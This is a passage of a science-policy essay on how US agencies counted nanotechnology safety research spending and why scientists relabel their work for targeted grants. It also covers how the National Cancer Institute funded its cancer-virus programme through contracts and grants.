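Several of the NSF projects tried to make better filters for water or gases, and others developed nanomaterials that could remove pollution from soil. NIOSH had counted work on sensors that use nanotechnology to detect toxic gases in a workplace. Such a sensor might save lives, but it does not help determine whether nanoparticles damage the lungs of the workers who make them. Other NIOSH projects did address that question, for instance by testing how the size of inhaled particles affects their toxicity.

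An error of $6.5 million is only about half a percent of the initiative's total, but it matters in the safety budget because that budget was so small. An agency can greatly increase its apparent spending on safety by counting a few ordinary projects as safety research.

The auditors also compared the remaining 97 projects with priorities that a government working group had published in August 2007. The group had ranked research needs in four of the five research areas, and 43 percent of the projects in those four areas addressed the two highest-ranked needs, while 37 percent addressed the two lowest. In the fifth area, human health, the group had ranked five needs equally, but 19 of the 43 projects concerned one of them, how nanomaterials interact with the body's molecules, cells and tissues. None of the 97 projects measured the general population's exposure to nanomaterials from factories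 and consumer products, or studied the health of people who had been exposed.

This pattern is consistent with scientists proposing risk research close to what they already knew, since many biologists study cells and few had surveyed people exposed to nanomaterials. But the comparison is a little unfair to the agencies, because they chose the projects before the working group published its priorities. Researchers may also need to learn how a particle affects cells before they can usefully survey exposed people.

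### A stricter count

Eight days before GAO released its audit, Andrew Maynard (2008) gave Congress a much lower estimate of the government's spending on risk research. In *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, he examined 246 projects that the initiative had listed in its February 2008 strategy for such research. The strategy put 2006 spending at $68 million. Maynard found that only 62 of the projects were highly relevant to risk and estimated that they had received about $13 million.

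Maynard had coordinated nanotechnology safety research at NIOSH and co-chaired the government's working group on nanotechnology risks before he became chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars in Washington.

GAO's auditors had asked a yes-or-no question about each project's main purpose. Maynard sorted projects into four grades:

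- Highly relevant projects focused specifically and explicitly on the risks of nanotechnology, or devoted most of their research to them.
- Substantially relevant projects focused on applications or basic science but had a substantial and explicit bearing on risk.
- Projects with some relevance might test a new drug and produce useful data on its hazards along the way.
- Marginally relevant projects were further away still, such as the development of a microscope that someone might later use to study nanoparticles.

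His top grade excluded some research that sounds like safety research, including general work on biological mechanisms, the development of measuring instruments, and drug projects that checked for side effects.

Unlike GAO, Maynard published the project titles. The projects he rated highly relevant include NIOSH's "Pulmonary Toxicity of Carbon Nanotube Particles", which received about $300,000 a year. He found only some relevance in an NSF centre for water purification, at $4 million a year, and an NIH project on an implanted device that collects data from sleeping mice, at about $400,000. He gave the lowest grade to the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, which received $28.6 million a year from NSF. The budgets on Maynard's list add up to far more than $68 million, so the initiative must have counted only part of some projects or left some out. He could not tell which, because the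 strategy gave no amounts for individual projects.

Maynard told the committee that the initiative was right to list every project with some relevance. But he said it had neither graded the projects nor published their costs, which made the total "highly misleading".

He had a reason to prefer a low figure, since he was asking Congress to reserve a tenth of the nanotechnology budget for risk research. His grades also depend on judgement. One of the most expensive projects in his top grade, at almost $950,000 a year, is an NIH programme on asthma, which apparently qualified because he included research that applied to nanoparticles from any source. He compared the $13 million with about $24 million that European countries spent on highly relevant research, although his own broader inventory of American projects had found $20.4 million. Using the broader figure reduces the gap with Europe from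 about $11 million to about $4 million.

The various counts for 2006 give very different answers:

| Who counted | What they included | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Maynard, official list | Highly relevant projects | 12.8 |
| Maynard, own inventory | Highly relevant projects | 20.4 |
| Maynard, official list | Highly and substantially relevant projects | 28.9 |
| GAO, five agencies | Projects primarily about risk | 30.5 |
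| NNI, annual crosscut | Projects that agencies judged to be primarily about risk | 37.7 |
| Maynard, own inventory | Highly and substantially relevant projects | 37.8 |
| NNI, 2008 strategy | Projects with any relevance to risk | 68 |

The highest figure is more than five times the lowest, although the people who produced them did not disagree about what was happening in the laboratories. The NNI's crosscut is within $100,000 of one of Maynard's estimates, but this is partly a coincidence, because he counted some projects that the government had missed and rejected others that it had included.

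### Ambiguous rules and inflated figures

The agencies had a reasonable excuse for some of the errors in 2006. Until 2004 the initiative sorted research under nine "grand challenges", one of which was to improve the environment with nanotechnology. NSF and NIOSH had begun many of the 22 projects under that scheme. The scheme that replaced it in 2005 had a category for the environmental risks of nanotechnology but none for its environmental uses, which is why officials said they had found no better category. The agencies also had no guidance on how to divide a large project between categories. NSF assigned a share of the money for its big nanotechnology centres to EHS research, while the other four agencies did not divide projects at all.

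Some errors also made the total too low. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran 15 projects on nanomaterial risks between 2004 and 2007, including a study of whether titanium dioxide in sunscreen passes through the skin. None of them appeared in the safety figures, because the agency had no research budget and did not track its nanotechnology spending. NIH left out drug delivery research that showed how toxic certain particles were and whether they built up in the body. These omissions suggest that officials were not only trying to make the figure as large as possible.

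But the new scheme had other categories for the 22 projects. It had one for nanomaterials and another for nanoscale devices and systems, and a filter or a gas sensor could have gone into either. NIH reported its drug delivery research under devices. The lack of a perfect category explains why an official might hesitate over how to classify a water filter, but not why NSF counted so many of its doubtful cases as safety research.

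GAO recommended that the White House science office, which oversees the initiative, give agencies better guidance on what to report. The office generally agreed with the findings but, according to GAO's testimony to the Senate that April, said its guidance was already extensive. It promised to review how agencies were following the guidance.

Reported spending on EHS research grew from about $38 million in 2006 to $90 million in 2010. For its 2012 report, GAO again examined how this money was spent, reviewing 236 projects from seven agencies. It could not determine whether 43 of them, or 18 percent, were primarily about risk. Those 43 projects had received about $15 million. The percentage is almost the same as in 2006, but in 2008 GAO had concluded that some projects were not primarily about risk, while in 2012 it said only that this was unclear.

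Some of the 43 projects were difficult to classify, and a careful official could put them in either category. Several concerned drugs that use nanotechnology, and the FDA's parent department pointed out that the law requires the agency to weigh a drug's safety and effectiveness together. Others developed instruments that could measure nanoparticles for safety studies or many other purposes.

NSF officials gave a different explanation. They said they reported a project as EHS research if it had some relevance to the subject, although the definition clearly said "primarily". The auditors questioned 20 of the 49 projects that NSF reported for 2010, which accounted for $10 million of its $27.1 million. NIOSH and the FDA also took a shortcut, reporting all their nanotechnology research of this kind as EHS research because it matched their missions. The auditors questioned only 2 of 49 projects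 at NIOSH, but 9 of 29 at the FDA.

By 2010 NSF was probably inflating its figure, in the sense that it used a looser test than the official one and so reported a higher number. This need not have been an attempt to deceive Congress, and the auditors did not accuse anyone of that. They blamed the lack of detailed guidance. Still, critics were demanding more spending on risk, and a loose test made it easier to show an increase. NSF and the science office had both known since 2008 that the test was a problem, and a page of instructions would have taken little effort to write.

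The increase was mostly real. For the five agencies in both audits, spending that passed the auditors' test rose from $30.5 million in 2006 to $71.7 million in 2010, though the second figure includes about $8 million of temporary stimulus money at NIH. The amount these agencies reported to the auditors grew at nearly the same rate, so overcounting exaggerated how much they spent but barely affected the growth rate. The 2002 correction to the whole initiative's budget is different because the agencies had added existing money during the year, which exaggerated the growth.

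Other faults in the 2010 figures came from poor bookkeeping. Most agencies reported the money they had committed to projects, but the FDA switched that year to reporting the money it had authority to spend. NSF included its stimulus money in the nanotechnology total, while NIH and NIST left theirs out. NIH's keyword search missed a $35,000 piece of a larger safety project because its description contained none of the search terms. NIOSH later corrected its estimate for 2010, but the old figure was still on the initiative's website in February 2012.

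Officials told the auditors that the working group on risks had regularly discussed how to report EHS research. However, those discussions were about a separate list for the initiative's 2011 research strategy, and that list deliberately included projects that were not primarily about risk. For the annual crosscut, agencies still had only the short definitions in OMB's budget instructions. GAO eventually closed its 2008 recommendation as "not implemented" because nobody had issued the new guidance.

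## How scientists and universities rename their work, and why changing topic costs more

An agency can count an old project as new without the scientist who runs it knowing. But when the agency issues a call for proposals, each scientist who reads it must choose whether to ignore it, relabel her existing work, adjust that work slightly or change topic. Relabelling is often her best choice, even if she would like to help with the mission, because changing topic is much harder than changing a title.

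### The scientist's choice

Applying makes sense for her if

chance of winning × (grant − switching cost) > cost of applying

She incurs the switching cost only if she wins and has to do the work she promised. She incurs the cost of applying, including any pilot experiments needed to convince reviewers, whether or not she wins. If several responses pass this test, she should choose the one with the largest expected gain, which is the difference between the two sides.

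Suppose a call offers $2 million. The other numbers are also invented:

| Response | Chance of winning | Switching cost | Cost of applying | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the call | – | – | – | 0 |
| Relabel | 10% | 0 | $20,000 | $180,000 |
| Adjust at the margin | 15% | $600,000 | $50,000 | $160,000 |
| Change topic | 12% | $1,500,000 | $150,000 | −$90,000 |

For example, the gain from a marginal adjustment is 0.15 × ($2,000,000 − $600,000) − $50,000 = $160,000. The relabelled proposal has the lowest chance of being funded because it fits the call badly. A complete change of topic fits the call best, but reviewers doubt that a newcomer can do the work.

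Relabelling is narrowly the best choice here. If reviewers became slightly stricter and relabelling's chance of success fell below 9 percent, adjusting would be worth more. Adjusting would also be better with a larger grant. If the call offered $5 million, adjusting would be worth $610,000 and relabelling $480,000. But no increase in the grant would make a complete change the best choice, because it costs more than adjusting and is less likely to succeed. The agency would have to reduce the costs of switching instead. If it left the grant unchanged but paid for her pilot experiments and everything she lost by switching, changing topic would be worth $240,000 and she would choose it.

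How the agency defines the mission also affects the result. A definition as broad as the NNI's may cover her existing work. If that raises her chance to 15 percent, relabelling is worth $280,000.

The model leaves out many differences between scientists. Some care about the mission or are bored with their old topic, so switching is easier for them than their lost equipment and training would suggest. It is harder than usual for others, such as a microbiologist who needs a high-containment laboratory to study a biodefense germ. Ignoring a call is worth zero only to someone who has other money. A physicist whose university no longer pays for her experiments has to satisfy some funder or stop doing them.

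### What scientists told interviewers

In *The art of getting funded* (2006), Grit Laudel compared experimental physicists in roughly that position at Australian and German universities, where shrinking budgets had made researchers more dependent on outside funders. For a related paper, *The 'Quality Myth'* (2006), she interviewed 45 physicists in Germany and 21 in Australia. The physicists had developed strategies for choosing funders and adapting their research to suit them. These strategies differed between the two countries, which had different funding conditions, and between top scientists and the rest.

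Laudel found that adaptation affected the content of the research, including its quality and how innovative it was, which is evidence that scientists change more than their wording. But these changes do not always move the research towards the funder's goal. *The Way We Ask for Money* (Serrano Velarde, 2018) summarises earlier evidence that researchers who compete for funding tend to fit their plans to the available programmes, but also to avoid risky projects. A physicist who replaces a risky experiment with a safe one has changed her research without necessarily bringing it closer to the funder's goal.

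Scientists can also limit how much a policy changes their research. Morris and Rip (2006), in *Scientists' coping strategies in an evolving research system*, examined how life scientists in Britain dealt with uncertain funding and growing outside control. They found that the scientists could soften the effects of policy with their own strategies and compromises, some of them planned in advance. On this account, scientists bargain with funders, and the resulting research may be partly what each side wanted.

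Of the interview studies, Jane Calvert's comes closest to examining relabelling. She asked 49 researchers and policymakers in Britain and the United States what they meant by "basic research". The news service Science|Business summarised her 2006 paper, *Yes, but what do you mean by basic research?*, as saying that academics will call their work relevant to industry if a funder wants relevance, but will protest that it is pure research if someone asks whether a business could use it. The summary is more mocking than an academic paper would be. Her earlier paper, *The Idea of 'Basic Research' in Language and Practice* (2004), identified six definitions of basic research in use, which helps explain how a scientist can often give both answers honestly.

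The pressure to adapt is uneven, and scientists whose specialties are already in fashion have little to change. *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain*, which compares two groups of biomedical scientists, describes how competition for grants and the concentration of money on fewer specialties put considerable pressure on them to change their research. But the scientists differed greatly in how much they thought this pressure had affected their choice of problems.

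Researchers can also respond to funding without changing their research. *Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (Laudel, 2023) sorts the responses into four kinds: trying to change the supply of money, changing how they seek it, changing how they spend it and adapting the content of their work. Some scientists, for instance, use money awarded for a safe project to try something bolder. A funder who sees only the application would have trouble telling these responses apart, and the academic literature has little evidence on how common each one is. According to *Why Funding?*, the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, the effect of funding on the content of research has received too little attention.

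### The price of a new direction

Interviews can show that scientists adapt to money, but not how much money it takes. The economist Kyle Myers estimated this in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) by studying NIH's calls for proposals on narrow topics, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. NIH issued these calls alongside its ordinary grants and set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for each. With NIH's help, Myers assembled records of the scientists who applied to these and other programmes and of what they published before and after.

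Myers first asked whether the winners did research they would not have done otherwise. The winners might have been better scientists or closer to the topic to begin with, so comparing them with the losers would not answer this. He instead used the way NIH divides its decisions. His online appendix explains that applications go to a review panel for their scientific field but compete for money within the institute that covers the disease. Two equally good applications in the same field can therefore have different chances of funding if they go to different institutes and one has less money that year. Comparing scientists in this situation separates the effect of the grant from the quality of the applicant.

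In his summary of the study, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers reports that winners published more than losers and that their papers were closer to the goals of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. This is some of the best available evidence of additionality, since the losers show roughly what the winners would have done without the money. It suggests that targeted grants redirect scientists, but only for about as long as the money and the resulting papers last. But if the measure of similarity depends on vocabulary, part of the apparent redirection may be relabelling, which would probably stop when the grant ended.

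Myers then estimated how much extra money it takes to get scientists to change direction. For each call, he knew the amount on offer, how similar the topic was to each scientist's past work, and whether she applied. If two calls offer the same amount but scientists rarely enter the one further from their own work, the cost of that extra distance is the additional money that would make them equally willing to enter it. Myers's model also allowed for competition, because a scientist may stay away from a generous call if she expects too many rivals.

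By this method, a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to change her research by 30 percent, which is more than any of NIH's common grants provide. Such a change might mean making a vaccine against a different virus with the same animals and methods. An earlier version of the study, whose abstract Marginal Revolution reprinted in *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that moving a scientist's research by one standard deviation, which Myers called "a qualitatively small difference", took four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies an increase from about $330,000 to $1.3 million a year.

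These prices suggest that the invented example understates what the agency would have to pay. If a 30 percent adjustment cost the scientist $4 million, she would refuse a $2 million grant for it even if she were certain to win. Yet Myers often saw changes of that size in his data. The scientists who made them presumably had low switching costs or wanted to change anyway, so the estimate describes a typical scientist better than it describes the ones an agency can most easily attract.

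As a rough illustration, at that price the $464 million that agencies reported for the NNI's first year would have paid for 116 scientists to make a 30 percent change. The real number could be much higher, because the scientists who need the least money to switch would apply first and Myers studied medical research, not physics or chemistry. But the calculation shows how a large budget can have a small effect on what scientists study.

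The scientists who need the least money to change topic are mostly those who already work on something close to the new one. An American Economic Association chart of Myers's results shows that scientists' decisions to apply depended much more on how similar a call for proposals was to their past work than on how much money it offered. An agency that issues a narrow call therefore tends to get applications from people who already do similar work. They may do excellent work, and more of it, but they would probably have done part of what they propose anyway.

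Targeted calls may still be worth the money. In the 2018 version of the study, Myers thought their costs and benefits were quite similar to those of undirected research. By 2020 he concluded that productive scientists were more likely to pursue them, which might more than make up for the extra cost. He was surprised that funders did almost nothing to reduce that cost. He knew of no grant meant to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. Agencies expected papers even from scientists who were still learning a new subject.

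Longer grants might give a scientist who changes topic time to learn. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered academics across the country hypothetical grants with randomly chosen features and asked how each would affect their research strategy. Longer grants made respondents more willing to take risks, but only if they were tenured professors. Both longer and larger grants made respondents less concerned with speed. People do not always do what they say they would in a survey, but the result about tenure is plausible, because a young scientist may still have to publish before she comes up for promotion, however long the grant lasts.

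### Later evidence on switching

Research since 2024 mostly supports the idea that targeted money shifts scientists' topics temporarily and with drawbacks. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) cites Myers's study and two newer ones, Madsen and Nielsen (2024) and Mancuso and Broström (2026), as evidence that targeted funding can temporarily draw researchers away from familiar topics. Its own results suggest that these shifts could make their research less influential, and it endorses an earlier conclusion that the best way to promote a topic is to fund people who already work on it.

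That advice is sensible for a topic that already has specialists, but it would have been useless for molecular manufacturing in 2000, when hardly anyone had relevant experience. It also favours established fields whenever a mission is new, because their members can claim to have the closest expertise.

Changing discipline can be hard even for people who have little equipment or expertise to abandon. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes were already at a disadvantage if they wanted to change discipline. The penalty seemed to shrink by about three quarters if one of their recommendation letters came from someone who published in the new discipline, although the evidence was only suggestive. Applicants who changed discipline and got in were less likely to graduate than others and no more likely to produce exceptional work. The programmes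 may therefore have had good reason to prefer other applicants, but the effect of the letters suggests that they were also judging whom the applicant knew. In the invented example, this would be one reason the newcomer's chance of winning stays low even though her proposal fits the call.

A threat to their current work can also make scientists change topic. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) examines American researchers who had collaborated with Chinese scientists and found it harder to win grants once relations between the countries worsened. They became more likely to change topic, and those who did lost less federal funding than those who stayed. The switchers may have been more adaptable from the start, so changing topic may not be what protected them. Still, the pattern fits the model, since a scientist has more reason to change topic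 when her old work no longer brings in money. Mission funding that is added to the existing budget usually leaves the old grants in place, so it gives her less reason to switch.

*Collaboration, Integration, and Thematic Exploration in European Framework Programmes* (2026), a larger-scale study of the European Union's main research funding schemes, finds that new projects cluster close to existing themes and that most of the expansion into new territory came in the earlier programmes. High switching costs would produce this pattern. But the study compares the projects with a model that places them in themes independently of one another, and no sensible funder would distribute money that way. Some clustering occurs because science builds on earlier science.

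### What the spread of "nano" can show

Nanotechnology left an unusually visible record because a computer can search for the prefix "nano". In *Too Little, Too Late?*, Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) counted the papers with "nano" in their titles in the Science Citation Index, a database of journal articles. There were between 200 and 400 a year from 1985 to 1990, and 23,015 in 2003. Over a similar period, the number of National Science Foundation grants with "nano" in the title rose from at most a few dozen a year to almost 600.

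Bennett and Sarewitz thought some of this was "almost certainly" scientists relabelling existing research to follow the money, but they also attributed some of it to real advances in microscopes and materials. A scientist who bought an atomic force microscope and began to study surfaces she could not see before had good reason to rename her work.

The biggest jump in the count, from 378 in 1990 to 1,677 in 1991, is also the least reliable part of the record. Bennett and Sarewitz attributed it to federal funders' growing interest, and the National Science Foundation did start its first nanoscale programme in 1991. But that programme had only about $6 million, and most papers published that year must have reported research that began earlier. The database also started to include abstracts at about that time, so if the search covered more than titles, the added abstracts may explain the jump.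 The rest of the growth is harder to dismiss, but much of it came before the NNI, and the database covers scientists in many countries whom American agencies did not fund.

Other counts depend even more on the search. A search for every word beginning with "nano" can also find nanoseconds, nanograms and, if it ignores capital letters, NaNO3, the formula for sodium nitrate. *Global Trends in Cancer Nanotechnology* used this kind of search on medical papers from 2000 to early 2021. The search matched almost 800 different terms and returned 52,083 documents about cancer. The most common terms, such as "nanoparticle" and "nanomedicine", do belong to the subject, but a field defined by the prefix will grow whenever the prefix becomes popular.

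An analyst can also include work that its authors never called nanotechnology. *Global Nanotribology Research Output (1996–2010)* counts research on friction and wear at the nanoscale, but its total of 1,321 papers also includes results for "microtribology", which concerns larger scales. *Nanomaterials in the Environment* used search terms that included "graphene", "fullerene" and "quantum dot". These are names of materials, so the search could find a paper whose author had no interest in the nanotechnology label.

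That last approach suggests a way to look for relabelling. If the number of papers with the prefix rises quickly while the number on the same materials grows slowly, scientists are probably renaming their work more than changing it. If both numbers rise together, the field is probably expanding. Even then, an analyst would need to follow individual scientists to find out who had changed topic and who had joined from a university that had not been publishing before.

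Bennett and Sarewitz found the clearest sign of redirection in their own field, the study of the social effects of science. Scholars in the field had written almost nothing about nanotechnology in the 1990s, and took it up only when federal money for the subject appeared in about 2001. The National Science Foundation spent only about $10 million on research into nanotechnology's social effects in the initiative's first four years, out of about $750 million for all its nanotechnology research. It is not surprising that so little money was enough, since historians and sociologists can take up a new subject without buying new laboratory equipment.

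### Renamed centres and shared instruments

Universities face a similar choice to scientists, and renaming a building costs less than changing the research inside it. By 2013 the NNI had almost 100 interdisciplinary centres at universities and national laboratories, on subjects from cancer medicine to sensors, according to Physics Today's *US nano thrust tilts toward technology transfer* (2013). Bennett and Sarewitz speculated that universities had promoted their nanotechnology research more aggressively to journalists as they competed for the growing budget.

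Some of these places had older names. Cornell University opened a national facility for "submicron structures" in 1977, renamed it a "nanofabrication" facility in the late 1980s, and later gave it a name that includes "NanoScale". The first change came more than ten years before the NNI, so the initiative's money cannot explain it. The new name was also fairly accurate. Renaming can substitute for a change in the work, but here it followed a gradual one, as the tools for carving patterns into silicon improved and the patterns became smaller.

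By 2013 fewer researchers were packaging their ideas as "nano", according to Physics Today, and the White House official Thomas Kalil said that nanotechnology had "become too broad a category" for close collaboration. In 2010 the NNI had begun to set up narrower nanotechnology programmes on subjects such as solar energy and electronics. It was harder to relabel existing work to fit these, since a proposal to the solar programme had to involve solar cells as well as nanoscale research.

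Defenders of the broad label can reply that a laboratory may change after it is renamed. A new name can bring together people who had no reason to meet, and the money can buy instruments that make new experiments possible. There is some evidence for this. Eric Amis, a research director at the engineering company United Technologies, told Physics Today that the NNI had taught researchers to work in interdisciplinary teams and had created measurement facilities that companies could use. The historian Cyrus Mody said that the Environmental Protection Agency had gained a solid nanoscience group that it might not have had without the initiative. Both had seen the changes firsthand, but the magazine acknowledged that it was hard to tell which advances were due to the programme.

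Nicolas Battard (2014), in *Policy Makers' Influence on the Emergence of a New Scientific Discipline*, studied what changed inside the laboratories of six research teams in Ireland. The country had begun to fund nanotechnology in 2001. New centres followed, including one at Trinity College Dublin, and a national programme linked eight Irish universities with two in Northern Ireland. Battard distinguished three things a policy might change: the physical setting of research, the scientists' sense of which group they belonged to, and the way they thought about problems.

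He found that policymakers had partly reshaped the first to suit nanotechnology, while the other two still followed the established disciplines. Laboratories became what he called "technological hubs", where people from different backgrounds shared equipment, but scientists still faced barriers to working across disciplines. He concluded that policymakers were more involved in science than before but could not steer how scientists thought. Six teams in a small country are too small a sample to be conclusive, and ways of thinking may take longer to change than the period he studied. Still, his findings support the part of the defence about instruments much better than the part about collaboration.

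Instruments could matter more later, because they lower the cost of the next change of topic. In the invented example, a renamed centre might give the scientist equipment for a new topic, cutting her switching cost from $1.5 million to $400,000 and her cost of applying to $50,000. If a nearby colleague also lends her credibility and raises her chance of winning to 15 percent, changing topic is worth $190,000 and narrowly beats relabelling. Myers's finding that redirection fades after four to five years does not rule this out, since he studied fairly small grants for particular projects, and a shared microscope can outlast several of those. Measuring how often renamed laboratories later change topic this way would require following them for ten years or more and comparing them with similar laboratories that kept their old names.

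## How cancer money moved from directed contracts to basic biology

Scientists could relabel their work as nanotechnology because they proposed most of the projects themselves. The campaigners behind the War on Cancer instead wanted officials to plan the research and choose who did it. The National Cancer Institute (NCI) ran its search for cancer-causing viruses in roughly this way from 1964 until the late 1970s. The search never produced the vaccine its planners wanted, but by the 1980s its defenders credited it with one of the great discoveries of cancer biology, and some of the molecular biologists who had attacked it agreed.

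### The bargain of 1971

Mary Lasker began lobbying for cancer research soon after the Second World War. She and her husband Albert took over the American Cancer Society and ran its fundraising like a business. She believed that laboratories with enough federal money would find a cure, but in the 1950s she grew impatient and pressed for drug trials. Congress directed $3 million to chemotherapy in 1954. By 1957 NCI was spending almost half its budget on testing chemicals against cancer, according to the National Library of Medicine, so directed research was well established before the War on Cancer began.

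In December 1969 a committee that Lasker had founded bought full-page newspaper advertisements with the headline "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer". The advertisements quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy, as saying that a cure was close and the country lacked only the will, the money and the kind of planning that had just put a man on the moon. Lasker also wanted a new cancer agency, separate from NIH, that would report directly to the president as NASA did.

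Rettig (1977), in *Cancer Crusade*, traces how "a small but powerful elite" brought this idea to Congress. The Senate approved a panel of consultants in April 1970, and Lasker dominated the choice of its members. That December the panel recommended a new agency. Senator Ralph Yarborough, who had sponsored the panel, complained that the government spent $410 per person on defence and only 89 cents on cancer research, just over half what Americans spent on chewing gum.

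NIH and most biomedical scientists opposed the new agency. They argued that research at NIH benefited from contact between people in different fields. James Shannon, who had run NIH until 1968, wanted any new money to go to basic research through NIH. He complained about science policy made by "uncritical zealots" and publicity experts. Sol Spiegelman, the director of Columbia University's cancer institute, said that an all-out search for a cure would be like trying to reach the moon without knowing Newton's laws. The scientists could also lose funding, because universities relied more and more on NIH grants and a cancer agency might award its money differently.

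President Nixon asked for another $100 million for cancer research in January 1971, and most of the argument that year was about who would control it. In July the Senate voted 79 to 1 for a bill that would have made the cancer programme nearly independent of NIH. The House held four weeks of hearings in the autumn, listened more to the scientists, and passed its own version by 350 to 5. The act that Nixon signed on 23 December kept NCI inside NIH but let it send its budget request straight to the White House and gave the president the power to appoint its director. Lasker got the money and much of the access she wanted, and the scientists kept NIH's system of grants and study sections.

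The $1.59 billion in the act was a ceiling. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Fact Book* (1974), Congress appropriated $1.42 billion for the three years, which was still 38 percent of all the money it had given the institute since 1938. The table shows NCI's appropriations in millions of dollars, with a second column adjusted for consumer price inflation.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation | In 1970 prices |
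|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 190 | 190 |
| 1971 | 230 | 221 |
| 1972 | 379 | 352 |
| 1973 | 492 | 430 |
| 1974 | 551 | 434 |

NCI's budget nearly tripled in four years, and more than doubled even after inflation. The National Library of Medicine's remark that spending barely kept up with inflation in the 1970s therefore fits the years after 1973 much better than the whole decade. *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, by the sociologist Joan Fujimura (1988), puts NCI's 1984 budget at $1.2 billion, which is only about $450 million in 1970 prices. The War on Cancer gave the institute one large increase, followed by roughly a decade without real growth, so after 1973 a new line of research could grow quickly only if another one shrank.

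### Contracts and grants

NCI's two main ways of spending its money were contracts, where officials chose a task and then found an organisation to carry it out, and investigator grants, where a scientist proposed a project and a panel of other scientists judged it. The choice between them can determine which discipline benefits, even if nobody intends it to.

In March 1974, for example, NCI advertised a contract to expose rats over a long period to smoke from five types of cigarettes, which the institute would supply. Officials had already decided that the question was worth answering and that rats were the way to answer it. They would then compare the bids, visit the bidders, ask a committee that included outside scientists to judge technical merit, and negotiate a price. The winner was likely to be a laboratory that could house many rats and deliver results on time. A cell biologist who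 thought rats were the wrong approach could not use this contract to study the question another way.

The cell biologist could still apply for a grant to study how smoke damages chromosomes. Her application would go to a study section. If the toxicologist submitted his rat study to the same panel, its members might well find it sound but dull. After many such decisions, cell biology would have more money and toxicology less, although no official had compared the two fields.

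A committee that reviewed NCI's virus programme in 1974 concluded that much of the programme's testing and development work was absolutely necessary but "could never compete" in NIH's study sections.

Contracts also favour particular groups. In 1973 five of the seven largest recipients of NCI's contract money were commercial laboratories. The largest, Litton Bionetics of Maryland, received $16.5 million. The largest grant recipients were universities and cancer hospitals. Both kinds of money were concentrated, with 41 contractors receiving 65 percent of the contract money and 48 institutions receiving 74 percent of the grant money. But the grant money was split among many more projects, and the average grant was worth about $92,000, compared with about $203,000 for the average contract.

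Carl Baker, who directed NCI from 1969 to 1972, was the best-known advocate of contracts. A colleague told The Cancer Letter, a newsletter on cancer policy, that Baker had been "a major force in bringing contracting to the research efforts". Baker argues in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs* that staff who work on cancer full time may understand the whole subject better than a committee that meets for three days, three times a year. He has a point, since a study section sees only the applications it receives and cannot commission other experiments.

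Even so, the War on Cancer was never mainly a contract programme. The *Fact Book* divides NCI's research spending as follows, in millions of dollars, with estimates for 1974:

| | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | 120 | 158 | 218 |
| Research and support contracts | 110 | 126 | 169 |
| Agreements with other agencies | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 242 | 294 | 398 |

Contracts grew by more than half in two years, but grants grew faster and took about 63 percent of the increase. In June The Cancer Letter (1974) ran a headline saying that basic science was now getting more from NCI than the whole cancer programme had received in 1970. This was true if all grants count as basic science, since they came to more than the 1970 budget, but NCI classed only $86 million of its 1974 research as cancer biology.

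### The search for a human cancer virus

In 1911 Peyton Rous, a pathologist at the Rockefeller Institute, ground up a chicken's tumour, passed it through a filter too fine for bacteria and used the liquid to give other chickens the same disease. He suspected a virus. Few cancer researchers thought his finding mattered for people until the 1950s, when Ludwik Gross and others found viruses that caused leukaemia in mice. If a virus also caused leukaemia in children, a vaccine might prevent it, as the new polio vaccine had begun to prevent polio.

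Congress gave NCI an extra $1 million for research on viruses and cancer in 1958, and the institute spent it on grants. Some of the money was meant for established virologists. Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who developed the two polio vaccines, attended a planning meeting that September, and NCI's advisers recommended long-term support for outstanding scientists, including some who worked on polio. Cancer money had begun to draw in virology, a field with a recent success against polio, before anyone had found a human cancer virus.

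According to Baker, NCI's staff became dissatisfied with grants. Scientists had developed their cell cultures independently, and many cultures were contaminated or mislabeled, which made results hard to compare. The field also needed standard cells, viruses and antibodies in quantities that no company sold. So between 1960 and 1966 the institute moved towards contracts, which its planners fitted into a chart of goals and stages.

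The Special Virus Leukemia Program began in 1964 and later expanded into the Special Virus Cancer Program, usually called the Virus Cancer Program. Its aim was to find out whether viruses caused human cancers and, if so, to develop vaccines. By 1972 it was distributing $42 million a year through 131 contracts. NCI planned to spend about $60 million on it in 1974, a tenth of the institute's budget.

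The historian Robin Scheffler, whose book *A Contagious Cause* covers the programme, told the Cancer History Project that he had searched old journals and congressional testimony for the discovery that justified spending so much, and could not find it. Scientists had not agreed that human cancer viruses existed when the programme began, and Scheffler compared the programme to building a moon rocket "for a planet people couldn't agree was even out there". The Australian virologist Macfarlane Burnet thought the evidence was missing. Many doctors doubted the theory because their patients did not seem to catch cancer from each other, and some thought any search for causes distracted from treatment.

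Baker, by contrast, remembers great excitement over the mouse experiments in those years. The two accounts are compatible, because the evidence that viruses caused cancer in animals was strong and growing, and NCI was betting that the same would be true in people.

The bet also had political advantages. Scheffler (2013) notes in *Political Viruses* that in the late 1960s a human cancer virus and a vaccine seemed close, which gave molecular biologists and lay campaigners some common ground. Viruses were simple enough for biologists to study gene by gene, and senators could understand a vaccine. So not all the scientists who fought Lasker over the new agency opposed the research she wanted.

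### The Zinder report

Many scientists outside the programme resented it, and some of NCI's own staff criticised it. In 1973 the institute's advisory board asked nine scientists to review the programme, with Norton Zinder, a molecular geneticist at Rockefeller University, as chairman. The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* summarised their conclusions in March 1974.

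The committee's most serious finding was that members of the groups that reviewed contracts generally held generous contracts themselves, and that new members tended to become contractors. Until June 1973, contractors had often sat on the group that reviewed their own work. Contracts were renewed almost automatically, which the committee blamed for part of the "poor quality of some of the research". NCI's own scientists wrote contracts for outside laboratories to support their projects, which the committee called embarrassing if not illegal.

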